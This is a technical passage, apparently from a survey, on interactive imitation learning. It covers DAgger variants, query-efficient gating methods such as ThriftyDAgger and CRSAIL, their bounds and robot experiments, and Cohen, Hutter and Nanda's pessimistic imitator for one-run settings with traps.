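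When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the centre, but a real car might not survive the first round of training. If an early policy errs on 10 per cent of its steps and 1 per cent of those errors are fatal, it makes a fatal error once every 1,000 steps on average.

A small u does not remove this problem, because u counts only costs within the episode. A single step costs at most 1, so a crash on the last step adds at most 1, however long the repairs take. Resetting the kart between laps does not make u small either. If the kart had to stay where it fell until the end of the lap, an early fall would still cost most of that lap.

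One remedy is to let the expert take control during data collection. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that when control passes between the policy and the expert at random, the constant switching makes the system oscillate, so people find it hard to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over, and is told to do so whenever the system enters an unsafe state and to hand back control once it is safe. This makes the expert more like a mentor, but the expert must notice the danger in time to act.

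### Asking or only watching

The bounds T²ε and uTε are upper limits for two algorithms, so they don't rule out that a learner that only watches could do just as well, given a better algorithm or a better analysis. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which a policy with error rate ε loses an amount of order T²ε, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning copies the expert perfectly in that example after a single demonstration.

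The smallest shortfall that any learner can guarantee after N episodes in an environment with |S| states is of order |S|T²/N. This holds even for an active learner, which can choose its own actions in every episode and ask the expert about every state it visits. Cloning already achieves this order when the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation, so DAgger can't beat cloning in the worst case.

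In the worst case, however the learner uses its N episodes, each step of a later run has a chance of order |S|/N of reaching a state the learner has no information about. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess leads to a "bad" state with no reward and no exit. This can happen at any of T steps and lose up to T in reward, so the expected loss is of order |S|T²/N.

In this example, even the expert cannot recover from the bad state. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) calls the example pathological, because real experts, such as drivers, often can recover. It proves that if the expert loses at most u in reward when recovering from a mistake, an active learner can reduce its shortfall to order u|S|T/N. A learner that only watches the expert still has a worst-case shortfall of at least order |S|T²/N, even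 when u = 1. The table gives these bounds for 100 states, T = 1,000 and a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Recovery cost u = 2 | No recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Learner only watches | 100 | 100 |
| Learner acts and asks | 0.2 | 100 |

Their proof for the learner that only watches adds an exit to the bad state, where one of at least T actions leads back. The expert never visits the bad state, so the demonstrations never show the exit, and the learner has to guess among 1,000 or more actions. An active learner can enter the bad state by mistake, ask the expert once and know the exit from then on. Interaction helps here because the expert can show the learner how to undo its mistake, which no expert can do in a trap.

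A learner can also do better without any queries if it knows exactly how its actions change the environment, for example from an accurate simulator. For a deterministic expert, the 2020 work gives an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, that copies the expert in states that appear in the demonstrations and elsewhere chooses actions that make its overall pattern of visits resemble the expert's. Its shortfall is at most of order |S|T^(3/2)/N, or about 3 in the example, even if no one can recover from mistakes.

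### Counting episodes or counting answers

Bounds that grow with the number of states are no use for a robot with a camera, which never sees exactly the same image twice. In 2024, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra studied cloning with general classes of policies instead. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2025) summarizes their result. If the expert is deterministic and the learner's class contains B policies, including the expert's, the clone's shortfall after N demonstrations is at most of order (R ln B)/N, where R is the most reward an episode can bring. With the same number of episodes labeled by the expert, no interactive method can improve on this bound in general.

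The horizon enters this bound only through R, because the analysis treats the whole episode as one prediction. The chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode is of order ln B/N, and a departure loses at most R. With a million policies, R = 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is about 1.4, ignoring constants. The bound holds even if every departure is fatal. The learner also never has to act during training, so for tasks with traps this is a better guarantee than DAgger's, provided that the class contains the expert's policy.

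This is consistent with the quadratic bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. They let the expert's action vary freely with the state and the step, so ln B is proportional to |S|T. R can be as large as T, so the product again contains T². Cloning avoids the quadratic growth when one rule applies at every step, because each episode then supplies T examples of the same rule.

Li and Zhang reply that the episode is the wrong unit for measuring the expert's work. In DAgger, an expert who labels a 1,000-step episode gives 1,000 answers. They note that in the environment used to prove that interaction doesn't help, the agent stays in its starting state for the whole episode, so every answer after the first is a repeat. Counting episodes gives the same total whether the expert gives one answer per episode or 1,000.

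Their algorithm, STAGGER, asks for one answer per round. The learner runs its current policy for an episode, picks one of the states it visited at random, asks the expert about that state alone and updates the policy. After n answers its shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

uT(ln B + 2 ln(1/δ))/n.

Answering a query may take an expert more effort than recording one step of a demonstration. Let C be the ratio of the first effort to the second. With the effort needed for n answers, the expert could instead record Cn/T demonstrations of T steps, which would give cloning a bound of order RT ln B/(Cn). STAGGER's guarantee is therefore better if C is well below R/u.

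For example, let B be a million, T and R both 1,000, δ = 0.05, C = 1 and n = 100,000. If u = 2, STAGGER's shortfall is at most 0.4, while the bound for cloning is about 138, ignoring constants. If u = 1,000, STAGGER's bound rises to 198, and it no longer has an advantage over cloning.

The saving in answers requires more episodes. Collecting 100,000 answers now takes 100,000 episodes, whereas DAgger would get as many labels from 100. Li and Zhang assume that acting in the environment carries no penalty, which is reasonable in a simulator, but a robot that could damage itself would be at risk in 1,000 times as many episodes.

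The experiments with STAGGER used four simulated walking and running robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with episodes of 1,000 steps. On several of the tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier robots, Ant and Hopper. On Walker, a harder one, the results suggest that STAGGER would be worth using even if getting an answer from the expert took three times as much effort as recording a step.

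The experiments also included a version that queries the expert on every state in an episode. On Ant and HalfCheetah it needed far more labels than STAGGER, because early policies reached few useful states and the expert still had to label each episode to the end. It came closer to STAGGER on Hopper and Walker, where the simulator resets the robot when it falls, which left the expert fewer states to label in bad episodes.

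### Demonstrations for the cliff, queries for the slope

STAGGER starts with no knowledge of the task, so its first policies are poor. WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, starts from a set of expert demonstrations. It discards every policy that disagrees with the expert at any point in the demonstrations, then runs STAGGER on the remaining policies. Its guarantee is roughly the better of cloning's and STAGGER's, though the cloning part can be weaker by up to a factor of T.

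They prove that it can do much better than either, using an example about a cliff. The expert mostly drives along the edge, where any wrong action sends the car over for good. Now and then the car moves to a safe slope, where a wrong action leads to a rest area. The way out is easy for anyone who knows it, but the expert never enters the rest area.

Cloning fails because the demonstrations never show the way out of the rest area. To avoid the rest area, the clone would need demonstrations of nearly every state on the slope. STAGGER fails because its early policies keep going over the cliff, so it learns about the edge very slowly. WARM-STAGGER learns about the edge from demonstrations and the way out of the rest area from a query. With S states, cloning can still lose a constant fraction of the reward after a number of demonstrations proportional to S, as can STAGGER after a number of answers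 proportional to ST. WARM-STAGGER matches the expert with about S/T demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a constant number of answers.

In a simulation with 200 states on the edge and 1,000 on the slope, 800 recorded steps were enough for WARM-STAGGER to clearly outperform both other methods. With only 200 recorded steps, it still had to explore the edge before it could reach the slope safely. Learning the dangerous parts from recordings before exploring makes sense for tasks with traps, since an expert can demonstrate those parts without falling. However, this protects the learner only where the demonstrations cover the danger, and the algorithm cannot check that they do.

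On the MuJoCo robots, Li and Zhang gave each method a budget of 400 labels for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for HalfCheetah and Walker. When an answer was counted as the same effort as a recorded step, WARM-STAGGER did about as well as STAGGER, and better on Ant. When an answer was counted as twice the effort, WARM-STAGGER did best on all four robots, given a suitable share of demonstrations. These effort ratios are assumptions, because the experts were trained neural networks that can answer any number of questions. The theory also covers only a finite set of actions, while the robots' actions are continuous.

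### When the learner cannot copy the expert

The results on counting episodes and answers both assume realizability, which means that the expert's policy is in the learner's policy class. This assumption often fails when a small network learns from a large one. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that interaction also helps here, because the learner no longer has to be able to represent the expert's policy.

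The learner needs to represent only the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward from taking a given action now and letting the expert act from then on. The recovery cost is the largest gap, under this function, between the value of the expert's action and that of any other action. A value function can be much simpler than a policy. For example, the expert may choose among equally good actions in a complicated way, which the learner doesn't need to reproduce if only the reward matters.

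Their algorithm, OVI, learns the policy one step of the episode at a time. It runs the steps it has already learned and queries the expert on the states it reaches. It then finds the candidate value function under which the expert's answers score furthest above the learner's current choices, shifts the learner towards actions that score highly under that function, and repeats. Viano and colleagues prove that no method can do this efficiently from demonstrations alone. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of states, even with two candidate value functions and two-step episodes.

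In four standard control tasks, they trained networks with 2 to 64 neurons per layer to imitate an expert with 64. Cloning and DAgger did well at 64 neurons but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI performed well even with 2. The proven guarantee requires far more expert answers than these tests suggest. For episodes of 10 steps, a total reward of at most 1 and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, the bound is on the order of a billion answers. A variant reduces this to about 100,000, but the learner must still run about a billion episodes.

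In an artificial environment with many equally good actions, OVI matched the expert's reward much sooner than DAgger, but its paths never came to resemble the expert's, while DAgger's gradually did. This difference matters only if the value function leaves out some kinds of harm. A learner that follows the expert's paths may avoid those harms anyway, but if a learner matches only the reward, nothing in its training teaches it to avoid them.

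## Asking the expert about selected states only

In DAgger, the expert labels every state the learner visits, although many of the labels add nothing new. STAGGER reduces the labelling by having the expert label only one visited state per episode, picked at random. Other methods use a gating rule, a test applied at each state to determine whether to ask the expert.

### Borrowing from active learning

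Active learning is the study of learners that choose which examples an expert should label. The braking rules described earlier show why choosing helps. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be at any distance up to 100 metres. To find the expert's cut-off to within about a metre, a learner needs about 100 labels if the distances are random, but only seven if it always asks about the middle of the range where the cut-off may still lie. More generally, reaching an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels, but often only about log(1/ε) chosen ones.

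An imitation learner cannot use active learning directly, because active learning needs a large supply of unlabelled examples, which here must be states the expert would reach. To find those states, the learner has to let the expert choose the actions, and each choice is a query. Drawing states at random from all possible ones avoids these queries but wastes others on irrelevant states. In a bicycle-balancing task, for example, many of the randomly drawn states are falls that no action can stop.

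Judah, Fern and Dietterich (2012), in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, get the states from a simulator. Their first method, active forward training, learns a separate policy for each step of the episode. To train the policy for step 50, the learner repeatedly runs its policies for steps 1 to 49 in the simulator, which requires no queries, and an active learning algorithm chooses which of the resulting states to ask the expert about. Their second method, RAIL, learns one policy for all steps. It works in T rounds, each using states from runs of the previous round's policy.

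Let N_p(ε, δ) be the number of random labels needed for an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, and let N_a(ε, δ) be the number of chosen labels needed for the same guarantee. The table shows how many labels guarantee a total shortfall of at most r. The example uses T = 1,000, r = 10 and base-2 logarithms, and ignores constants and δ.

| | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learner only watches | T × N_p(r/T², δ) | 100 million |
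| Active forward training | T × N_a(r/T², δ/T) | 17,000 |
| RAIL | T × N_a(r/T³, δ/T) | 27,000 |

The first row overstates how much data a learner needs if it only watches the expert. Foster, Block and Misra's newer analysis of cloning implies that about 1,400 demonstrations, or 1.4 million recorded actions, are enough if the class contains a million policies. That is still at least 50 times as many actions as either active method needs. The active methods' advantage depends on realizability and shrinks if no policy in the class comes close to copying the expert.

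Judah and colleagues also tested a practical version of RAIL, in which five policies vote on what to do in each simulated state. The learner scores each state by multiplying the policies' disagreement by how common the state is, then asks the expert about the state with the highest score. It learned to balance a pole on a cart with 30 to 35 queries, while a learner that followed the expert's run from the start needed about 100. When states were not weighted by how common they were, it did very badly at balancing the bicycle. An older method, which asks whenever its confidence falls below an automatically set threshold, became confident too early on the cart-pole task and never reached the best performance.

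### Asking while the right answer is in doubt

All these label counts assume that the expert always gives the right answer. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, allow for an expert who answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The learner has to match a policy that always takes the expert's most likely answer. The margin in a state is the gap in probability between the expert's most likely and second most likely answers.

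Suppose the two actions are "brake" and "drive on". Let f(x) be the probability that the expert says "brake" in state x minus the probability of "drive on". The sign of f(x) gives the right action, and its absolute value is the margin. The learner keeps an estimate of f and a width Δ(x), the largest gap at x between its estimate and any function that is still plausible. A function is plausible if its total squared difference from the learner's past predictions, over the states it asked about, is below a set limit. The learner asks the expert when the absolute value of its estimate at x is at most Δ(x).

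If the estimate is 0.6 and the width is 0.3, every plausible value lies between 0.3 and 0.9. All of these values favour braking, so the learner brakes without asking. If the estimate is 0.2 and the width is still 0.3, the value could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5. Either action could be right, so the learner asks. Once further answers have reduced the width to 0.1, the learner stops asking in that state, even though the estimate still implies a 40 per cent chance that the expert would say "drive on".

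The learner needs more answers in states where the margin is small. Suppose answers in one state give no information about other states, and the limit on the squared difference is 4. After n answers in a state, the width there is about 2/√n. The learner stops asking after about 16 answers if the margin is 0.5, and after about 400 if it is 0.1. If the expert is equally likely to give either answer, the learner never stops. With more than two actions, the rule compares the estimated margin with 2γΔ(x), where γ is a constant that reflects how sharply the expert's probabilities change with f.

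For N episodes of T steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

regret ≤ T × m + T²L/ε²

queries ≤ T × m + T²Ld/ε².

Here ε is any margin we choose, and m is the number of steps, over all episodes, at which the comparison policy would meet a margin of ε or less. L measures how hard f is to fit at each step and is about ln B for a class of B functions. The eluder dimension, d, is the length of the longest sequence of states in which, at every state, some function in the class is clearly wrong even though it was nearly right on all the earlier ones. It is of order k for linear functions with k parameters, but it can be as large as B − 1 for a class of B functions.

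The eluder dimension affects only the number of queries. When the learner doesn't ask, its action is right with high probability, so nearly all its mistakes happen in states where it does ask, and the answers there improve its estimate. But it may ask in many states where its estimate is already right, because it can't yet rule out some other function. Sekhari and colleagues prove that some extra querying of this kind is unavoidable. In the simpler problem of n separate decisions, they give a class of √n functions for which any learner that makes fewer than √n queries can have a regret of at least √n.

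The count m covers only states that the comparison policy would reach. A human driver may be sure what to do on a normal journey but unsure how to get out of a skid that the learner caused. The driver's doubts about the skid do not weaken the bounds.

For example, suppose T = 100, B = 1,000,000, d = 10, ε = 0.5 and m = 0. Over a million episodes, the regret is at most about 0.55 per episode, out of a possible 100. The learner makes about 5.5 million queries, compared with 100 million for DAgger. But for fewer than about 55,000 episodes, the bound on queries is no better than asking about every state.

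Being able to ask the expert helps much more when the expert is noisy. A learner that only watches a noisy expert may need on the order of 2^T demonstrations for an episode of T steps, or about a million for 20 steps.

The exact rule requires searching every function in the class, which is practical only for simple classes. In a cart-pole test, Sekhari and colleagues approximated the rule with a small neural network. The learner matched DAgger's final performance with far fewer queries, but it took more episodes.

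### Gates for robots

Robots need gating rules they can compute quickly. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) train a second network to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. In their method, SafeDAgger, the expert drives whenever the network predicts a difference above the threshold, and labels only those states.

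They tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator, using a hand-written program as the expert. After the initial demonstrations, SafeDAgger and DAgger each trained on 70,000 more labelled images, but DAgger's were chosen at random. SafeDAgger improved faster, and after three rounds its policy drove the test tracks perfectly. The gate also improved the safety of a cloned policy trained only on the initial demonstrations. This policy finished all its laps when the expert could take over at flagged moments, which made up about 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic.

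Disagreement is a poor measure of danger, though, because a large difference in steering may be harmless on a wide road while a small one may be fatal next to a wall. The test also ignored the brakes, so a failure to brake did not count as disagreement.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (*EnsembleDAgger*, 2018) add a measure of how unfamiliar a state is. They train several networks on the same data, and these tend to agree near the training states and differ elsewhere. The learner acts only if the networks' outputs vary little and their average is close to the expert's action. The original version is meant to keep the learner out of danger during training. It saves no labels, because the expert labels every state. When Menda and colleagues trained a pendulum controller using only the condition on closeness to the expert's action, the learner was allowed to act in scattered, often dangerous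 states where it agreed with the expert by chance.

The method assumes that experts stay well away from danger, so unfamiliar states are the risky ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert must often pass close to danger to reach the goal. For example, a surgeon may work next to an artery in every operation, so the most dangerous states are also familiar ones.

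*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines novelty with risk. It measures novelty by the variance among several networks, and risk by a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will fail if it carries on alone. A human takes over if either is too high. The user chooses a budget, such as 1 per cent of steps, and the algorithm sets each threshold so that about that share of previously visited states would exceed it. This makes the human's workload predictable, but the budget then determines how much risk the robot accepts. The risk estimate also treats all failures alike, so dropping a part counts the same as breaking the arm.

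In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Each method started with 30 human demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps, in episodes of at most 175 steps. During training, a human helped through a keyboard. Hoque and colleagues then tested each policy 100 times without help. The comparison included LazyDAgger, a version of SafeDAgger that returns control to the robot only after the predicted difference falls below a second, lower threshold. The middle columns give averages per successful training episode.

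| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Unaided successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | none | none | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

Removing either part of the gate reduced the successes to 49. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human least but needed more than twice as many human actions as any other method in the table. Whether this saves effort depends on how long it takes to switch control to the human and back. If this takes as long as L robot steps, the total burden per episode is 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if L is more than about 38, but this calculation leaves out the time that HG-DAgger's human spends watching the robot.

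### Distance from the labelled states

*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) introduces CRSAIL, a method that measures novelty without extra networks, using the distance from each visited state to its fifth-nearest labelled state. After each episode, CRSAIL queries the expert about every visited state whose distance exceeds a threshold.

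CRSAIL sets the threshold by conformal prediction, which calibrates a cut-off on past cases so that a chosen share of similar new cases will fall below it. The learner first runs its cloned policy and records each state's distance. If the user sets a parameter α to 0.93, the threshold is the distance that about 93 per cent of those states exceed. If later states came from the same source, CRSAIL would ask the expert about no more than roughly 93 per cent of them. They do not, because the policy changes and each state depends on the one before, so Firouzkouhi and colleagues treat this only as an idealized guarantee. Even if it held, the guarantee would cover only how often the learner asks, not how often it errs when it doesn't ask.

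CRSAIL queries the expert much less often than α suggests. The threshold stays fixed while the labelled states accumulate, so fewer and fewer new states are far enough from all of them to trigger a query. On one task, an α of 0.5 led to queries on only 6 to 11 per cent of states.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues tested every method on three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object to a target, and hopping on one leg. For each task, they ran each method from 25 sets of demonstrations, with α between 0.93 and 0.95 for CRSAIL. The experts were trained networks. All figures in the table are percentages of DAgger's label count. The last column counts only the labels requested until a policy first earned 95 per cent of the expert's reward, and is calculated from their averages for each size of demonstration set.

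| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL | CRSAIL, until expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 10.0 | 9.8 | 3.4 | 11 |
| Pusher | 54.2 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 45 |
| Hopper | 86.2 | 27.6 | 36.7 | 63 |

The version of EnsembleDAgger in this comparison labels only some states. CRSAIL reached expert level in 74 of its 75 runs, and ThriftyDAgger in 61. The last column is a fairer measure of the saving, because DAgger keeps asking the expert about every state even after it has learned the task. Stopping DAgger at that point would avoid many of its label requests without any gating rule.

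CRSAIL did worst on the hopping task, where the expert usually falls after a few hops. The expert's demonstrations include many states just before a fall, so a state can be close to the labelled ones and still be dangerous.

### Before the action or after the episode

A gate can reduce the number of labels whether the expert answers before or after the action, but only an answer before the action can prevent an error. SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger let the expert act in the flagged states. CRSAIL queries the expert after the episode, and Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm does so after each action. RAIL queries the expert about simulated states, where an error does no harm.

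The machine in the earlier example errs with probability 0.001 on each of 1,000 steps. If every error is fatal, the chance of a fatal error during the run is 63 per cent. If a gate catches 99 per cent of the errors before they happen and the expert acts correctly each time, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. If the gate only selects states for the expert to label afterwards, the chance in that run remains 63 per cent. Even when the gate catches errors beforehand, the chance rises to 63 per cent over 100,000 steps unless the machine improves.

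SafeDAgger may improve slowly in states where its second network wrongly lets the learner act. The expert does not label those states, so the new data contain no correction for either network.

Asking beforehand also demands more of the expert, who has to be ready to take over at once. Zhang and Cho tried predicting disagreement one second ahead, which would give a human some warning, and got similar results. Labels given afterwards can wait until the expert has time, but they may be less accurate for some tasks. Zhang and Cho note that people drive badly when the car does not respond to their steering, as happens when they label a drive that the learner controls.

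### One run without resets

None of the bounds on imitation gives a useful guarantee for a single run without resets. Judah and colleagues assume a simulator that the learner can restart as often as it likes. Sekhari and colleagues measure regret over many episodes, and the factor T in their bound allows for a mistake that loses the reward for the rest of its episode. For a single episode, their bound is at least of order T²L/ε², while the learner can lose at most T. SafeDAgger keeps DAgger's guarantee only if its threshold rises until the expert no longer intervenes. Label counts also leave out the work of resetting. *Physical AI* notes that resets between attempts with real robots often take human effort, and that a failure may leave the robot unable to continue with its plan.

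Sekhari and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no resets, for the simpler problem of separate decisions. The states can come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. Over n decisions, the regret is at most of order εm + L/ε, where m now counts the states with a margin of ε or less. But this regret counts only wrong answers in the states that arise, so in the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent's fatal first move would count as one wrong answer.

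Their rule could still help there, because it uses only information available before the learner acts. If the learner asked first and carried out the answer, and the expert never erred, then with high probability the learner would take the expert's action at every step, whether it asked or not, and would enter a trap only if the expert did. This requires the function class to contain the true function, and the number of queries stays small only if the eluder dimension is small. It also requires a reliable expert, since an expert choosing between two actions with a margin of 0.6 gives the wrong answer one time in five. Plaut and colleagues prove safety for an agent that uses a nearest-neighbour test to decide whether to ask before acting, under different assumptions about the mentor.

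## Imitation when the environment never resets

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove bounds on imitation for a learner that gets only one run, without resets, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. DAgger's theory, by contrast, suits a driver who gets a new car after every crash. An accurate enough simulator could supply resets, but some tasks are too hard to simulate. The paper's example is a sales representative who writes to potential clients. A relationship with a client can't be restarted, and no simulation could predict every client's needs.

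Their learner, the imitator, queries a mentor (which they call a "demonstrator") before an action takes effect. It tries to take each action as often as the mentor would, so that events unfold much as they would have with the mentor in charge. It pursues no reward and only has to predict the mentor, so it needs no model of the environment, which may contain any number of traps. The mentor may act partly at random and consider the whole history. The main assumption is realizability, meaning that one of the imitator's models of the mentor must be exactly right.

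### Acting on the lowest estimate

The imitator begins with a finite or countable list of mentor models, each with a prior weight. Each model gives the probability of each action after any history. At every step, the imitator does the following.

1. It ranks the models by their current weight, given the mentor's answers so far.
2. It selects the top models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, so at most 1/α models can qualify.
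3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any top model assigns, and takes the action itself with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, it queries the mentor, who chooses the action.
5. After a query, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its own actions carry no information about the mentor, so they leave the weights unchanged.

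The idea comes from Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst case among a set of the most plausible world models. A model that drops out of this set can return later, whereas Kosoy's agent discards hypotheses permanently.

Suppose there are two actions and two top models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5. The lowest estimate is 0.5 for the first action and 0.3 for the second, so the imitator takes the first action itself with probability 0.5, takes the second with probability 0.3, and queries the mentor with the remaining probability of 0.2.

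If the 0.7 and 0.3 model is true, the second action's total probability is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1 + θ = 1.2 times the mentor's 0.3. As long as the true model is among the top models, no action's total probability can exceed 1 + θ times the mentor's probability. The imitator's own share is at most the mentor's probability, because it is the minimum over a set that includes the true model, and the query adds θ times the mentor's probability.

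### How often the imitator asks

Let w be the prior weight of the true model and |A| the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³.

The sum runs over infinitely many steps, so the query probability has to shrink. Like the pessimistic agent, the imitator may still ask infinitely often, but the expected number of queries in T steps is at most of order T^(2/3). Making the horizon 1,000 times as long therefore raises this bound by a factor of about 100. Cohen and Hutter had no such rate for their agent, though it had the harder task of earning reward.

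The cube appears because the imitator learns only when it asks. In ordinary prediction, where the learner sees every answer, the squared disagreement among the top models has a finite sum. Here the imitator sees an answer only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ.

A second theorem shows that the true model stays among the top models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. A smaller α raises this bound but keeps more models in the top set, so their predictions differ more and the imitator asks the mentor more often. The table shows this trade-off for the two-model example with equal prior weights. The last column is calculated from how quickly the mentor's answers separate the two models.

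| α | Chance of ever dropping the true model | Bound on the sum of θ³ | Queries until the false model drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | at most 10% | 960,000 | about 40 |
| 0.005 | at most 1% | 960 million | about 65 |
| 0.0005 | at most 0.1% | 960 billion | about 95 |

With α = 0.005, the 65 queries take about 330 steps, and the cubes add up to about 2.6, while the theorem's bound is 960 million. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could remove it. The proof bounds the error of a weighted average of models. A top model may have a weight as small as α in that average, so its error may be 1/α times as large. Squaring the error gives two factors of 1/α, and summing over up to 1/α top models gives the third.

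### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Acting like the mentor on most steps is not enough, since one different action can change everything that follows. The last of the theorems therefore concerns whole events, such as a crash at some point in the first T steps. Let p be the event's probability if the mentor acts throughout, let s be the bound on the sum of θ³, and let z = T²s/(27p). The probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true model among the top models throughout, is at most

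T²s / [ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z^(1/3))]³.

This goes to zero as p does. Adding α/w covers the runs in which the true model drops out.

The theorem also assumes "fairness", meaning that the environment and the mentor respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A client who dislikes dealing with machines would violate this assumption. In the online discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a summary of the work by its authors, Kosoy raises the related worry that a dangerous strategy might exploit the physical difference between a person's action and a machine's identical action.

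Cohen and colleagues consider this theorem important because harm may have no upper limit. Earlier theories of imitation assume a cap on the possible loss and then bound the expected loss. If the cap is 1 and the learner's expected loss is within 0.01 of the mentor's, the learner might still have a 1 per cent chance of causing the worst possible event, even if the mentor's chance is one in a billion.

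They argue that the mentor's own probabilities are evidence of how bad an event is, because people generally take the most care to avoid the worst outcomes. On this view, a rise in an event's probability from 1 to 2 per cent is much less worrying than a rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent. The mentor might have an arbitrarily good reason for never causing an event. The theorem preserves this ordering without requiring anyone to quantify the harm.

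However, the bound is very weak because it is polylogarithmic. For tiny p, it shrinks only like 1/[ln(1/p)]³, so squaring p divides it by only about eight. For the two-model imitator with α = 0.005 and T = 1,000, the theorem guarantees a risk of at most 1 per cent only if the mentor's risk is below about one in 10^199,000. A cruder argument gives a better bound over so few steps. Since θ is at most 1, each step can at most double the probability of a course of events, so a mentor's risk of one in 10^303 is enough for the same guarantee.

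The theorem also does not bound expected harm. Suppose an event does harm h and the mentor keeps its probability at 1/h, so the expected harm is 1. Under the theorem, the imitator could still cause the event with a probability of order 1/(ln h)³. The expected harm could then be of order h/(ln h)³, which grows without bound as h increases.

The guarantee is much stronger for events the mentor would never cause. The mentor's probability of causing such an event is zero, and doubling zero any number of times still gives zero. The imitator can therefore cause the event only if the true model has dropped out, which happens with probability at most α/w. Kosoy deals with the same case by requiring that a mentor never enter a trap.

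The actual risk may be far below the bound for other events too. In the two-model example, the mentor would take the second action ten times in a row with probability 0.3^10. The imitator does so with probability 0.36^10, which is about six times as high. In the online discussion, Michael Cohen says he is 75 per cent confident that the gap between the proven bound on the imitator's risk and the mentor's risk is a weakness of the proof, not of the algorithm.

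### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation consists of answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the mentor says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible mentors.

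A client quits once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after the first recommendation that lacks one.

With α set to 10^−14, the imitator made 487 queries on average (plus or minus 53) in runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. It queried on 1.5 per cent of the steps, but this figure slightly understates its reliance on the mentor, because clients ask for a restaurant on only three-eighths of the steps and every model predicts no action on the rest. The imitator consulted the mentor on about 4 per cent of the actual requests.

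Acting on the lowest estimate explains why no one quit. At first, some top models give zero probability to recommending a given client a restaurant without a star, so the imitator leaves all such recommendations to the mentor. If the client doesn't always want a star, the mentor will soon recommend a restaurant without one, which rules those models out.

The imitator stays cautious about finer differences for longer. After 1,000 steps of one run, the top models' probabilities for a particular recommendation to the second client ranged from 0.11 to 0.44. The most probable model gave 0.22, but the imitator used 0.11, the lowest of these.

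If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10^50 here, which is far too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The experiment is encouraging about how often the algorithm actually queries the mentor, but it is an easy case because the true mentor is on the list by design and the 12 probabilities can be learned separately.

### The prior weight of the truth

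Since α must be smaller than w, the true model's prior weight, the bound on queries effectively grows like 1/w⁴. Halving w multiplies the bound by 16. Designers also have to guess w, because they would not need an imitator if they already knew the mentor's policy. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but give no general advice on estimating w.

The suggested remedy, as for the pessimistic agent, is a trial period in which the mentor chooses every action. If each of the mentor's answers eliminates half the remaining weight, 19 answers raise the true model's weight from one in a million to about a half. But if each answer eliminates only one of a million models, the true model's weight barely changes.

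The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the second possibility in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are N equally likely models and N decisions. On one decision, all the false models predict the same catastrophic action and only the true model predicts a different one. On each of the other decisions, a different false model is the only one that doesn't predict the right action. Exactly one model therefore differs from the rest on every decision, and the learner can't tell when that model is right, so it has to query the mentor N times, or 1/w. Cohen accepts the conclusion but considers the case unrealistic, because most false models would make obvious mistakes early on.

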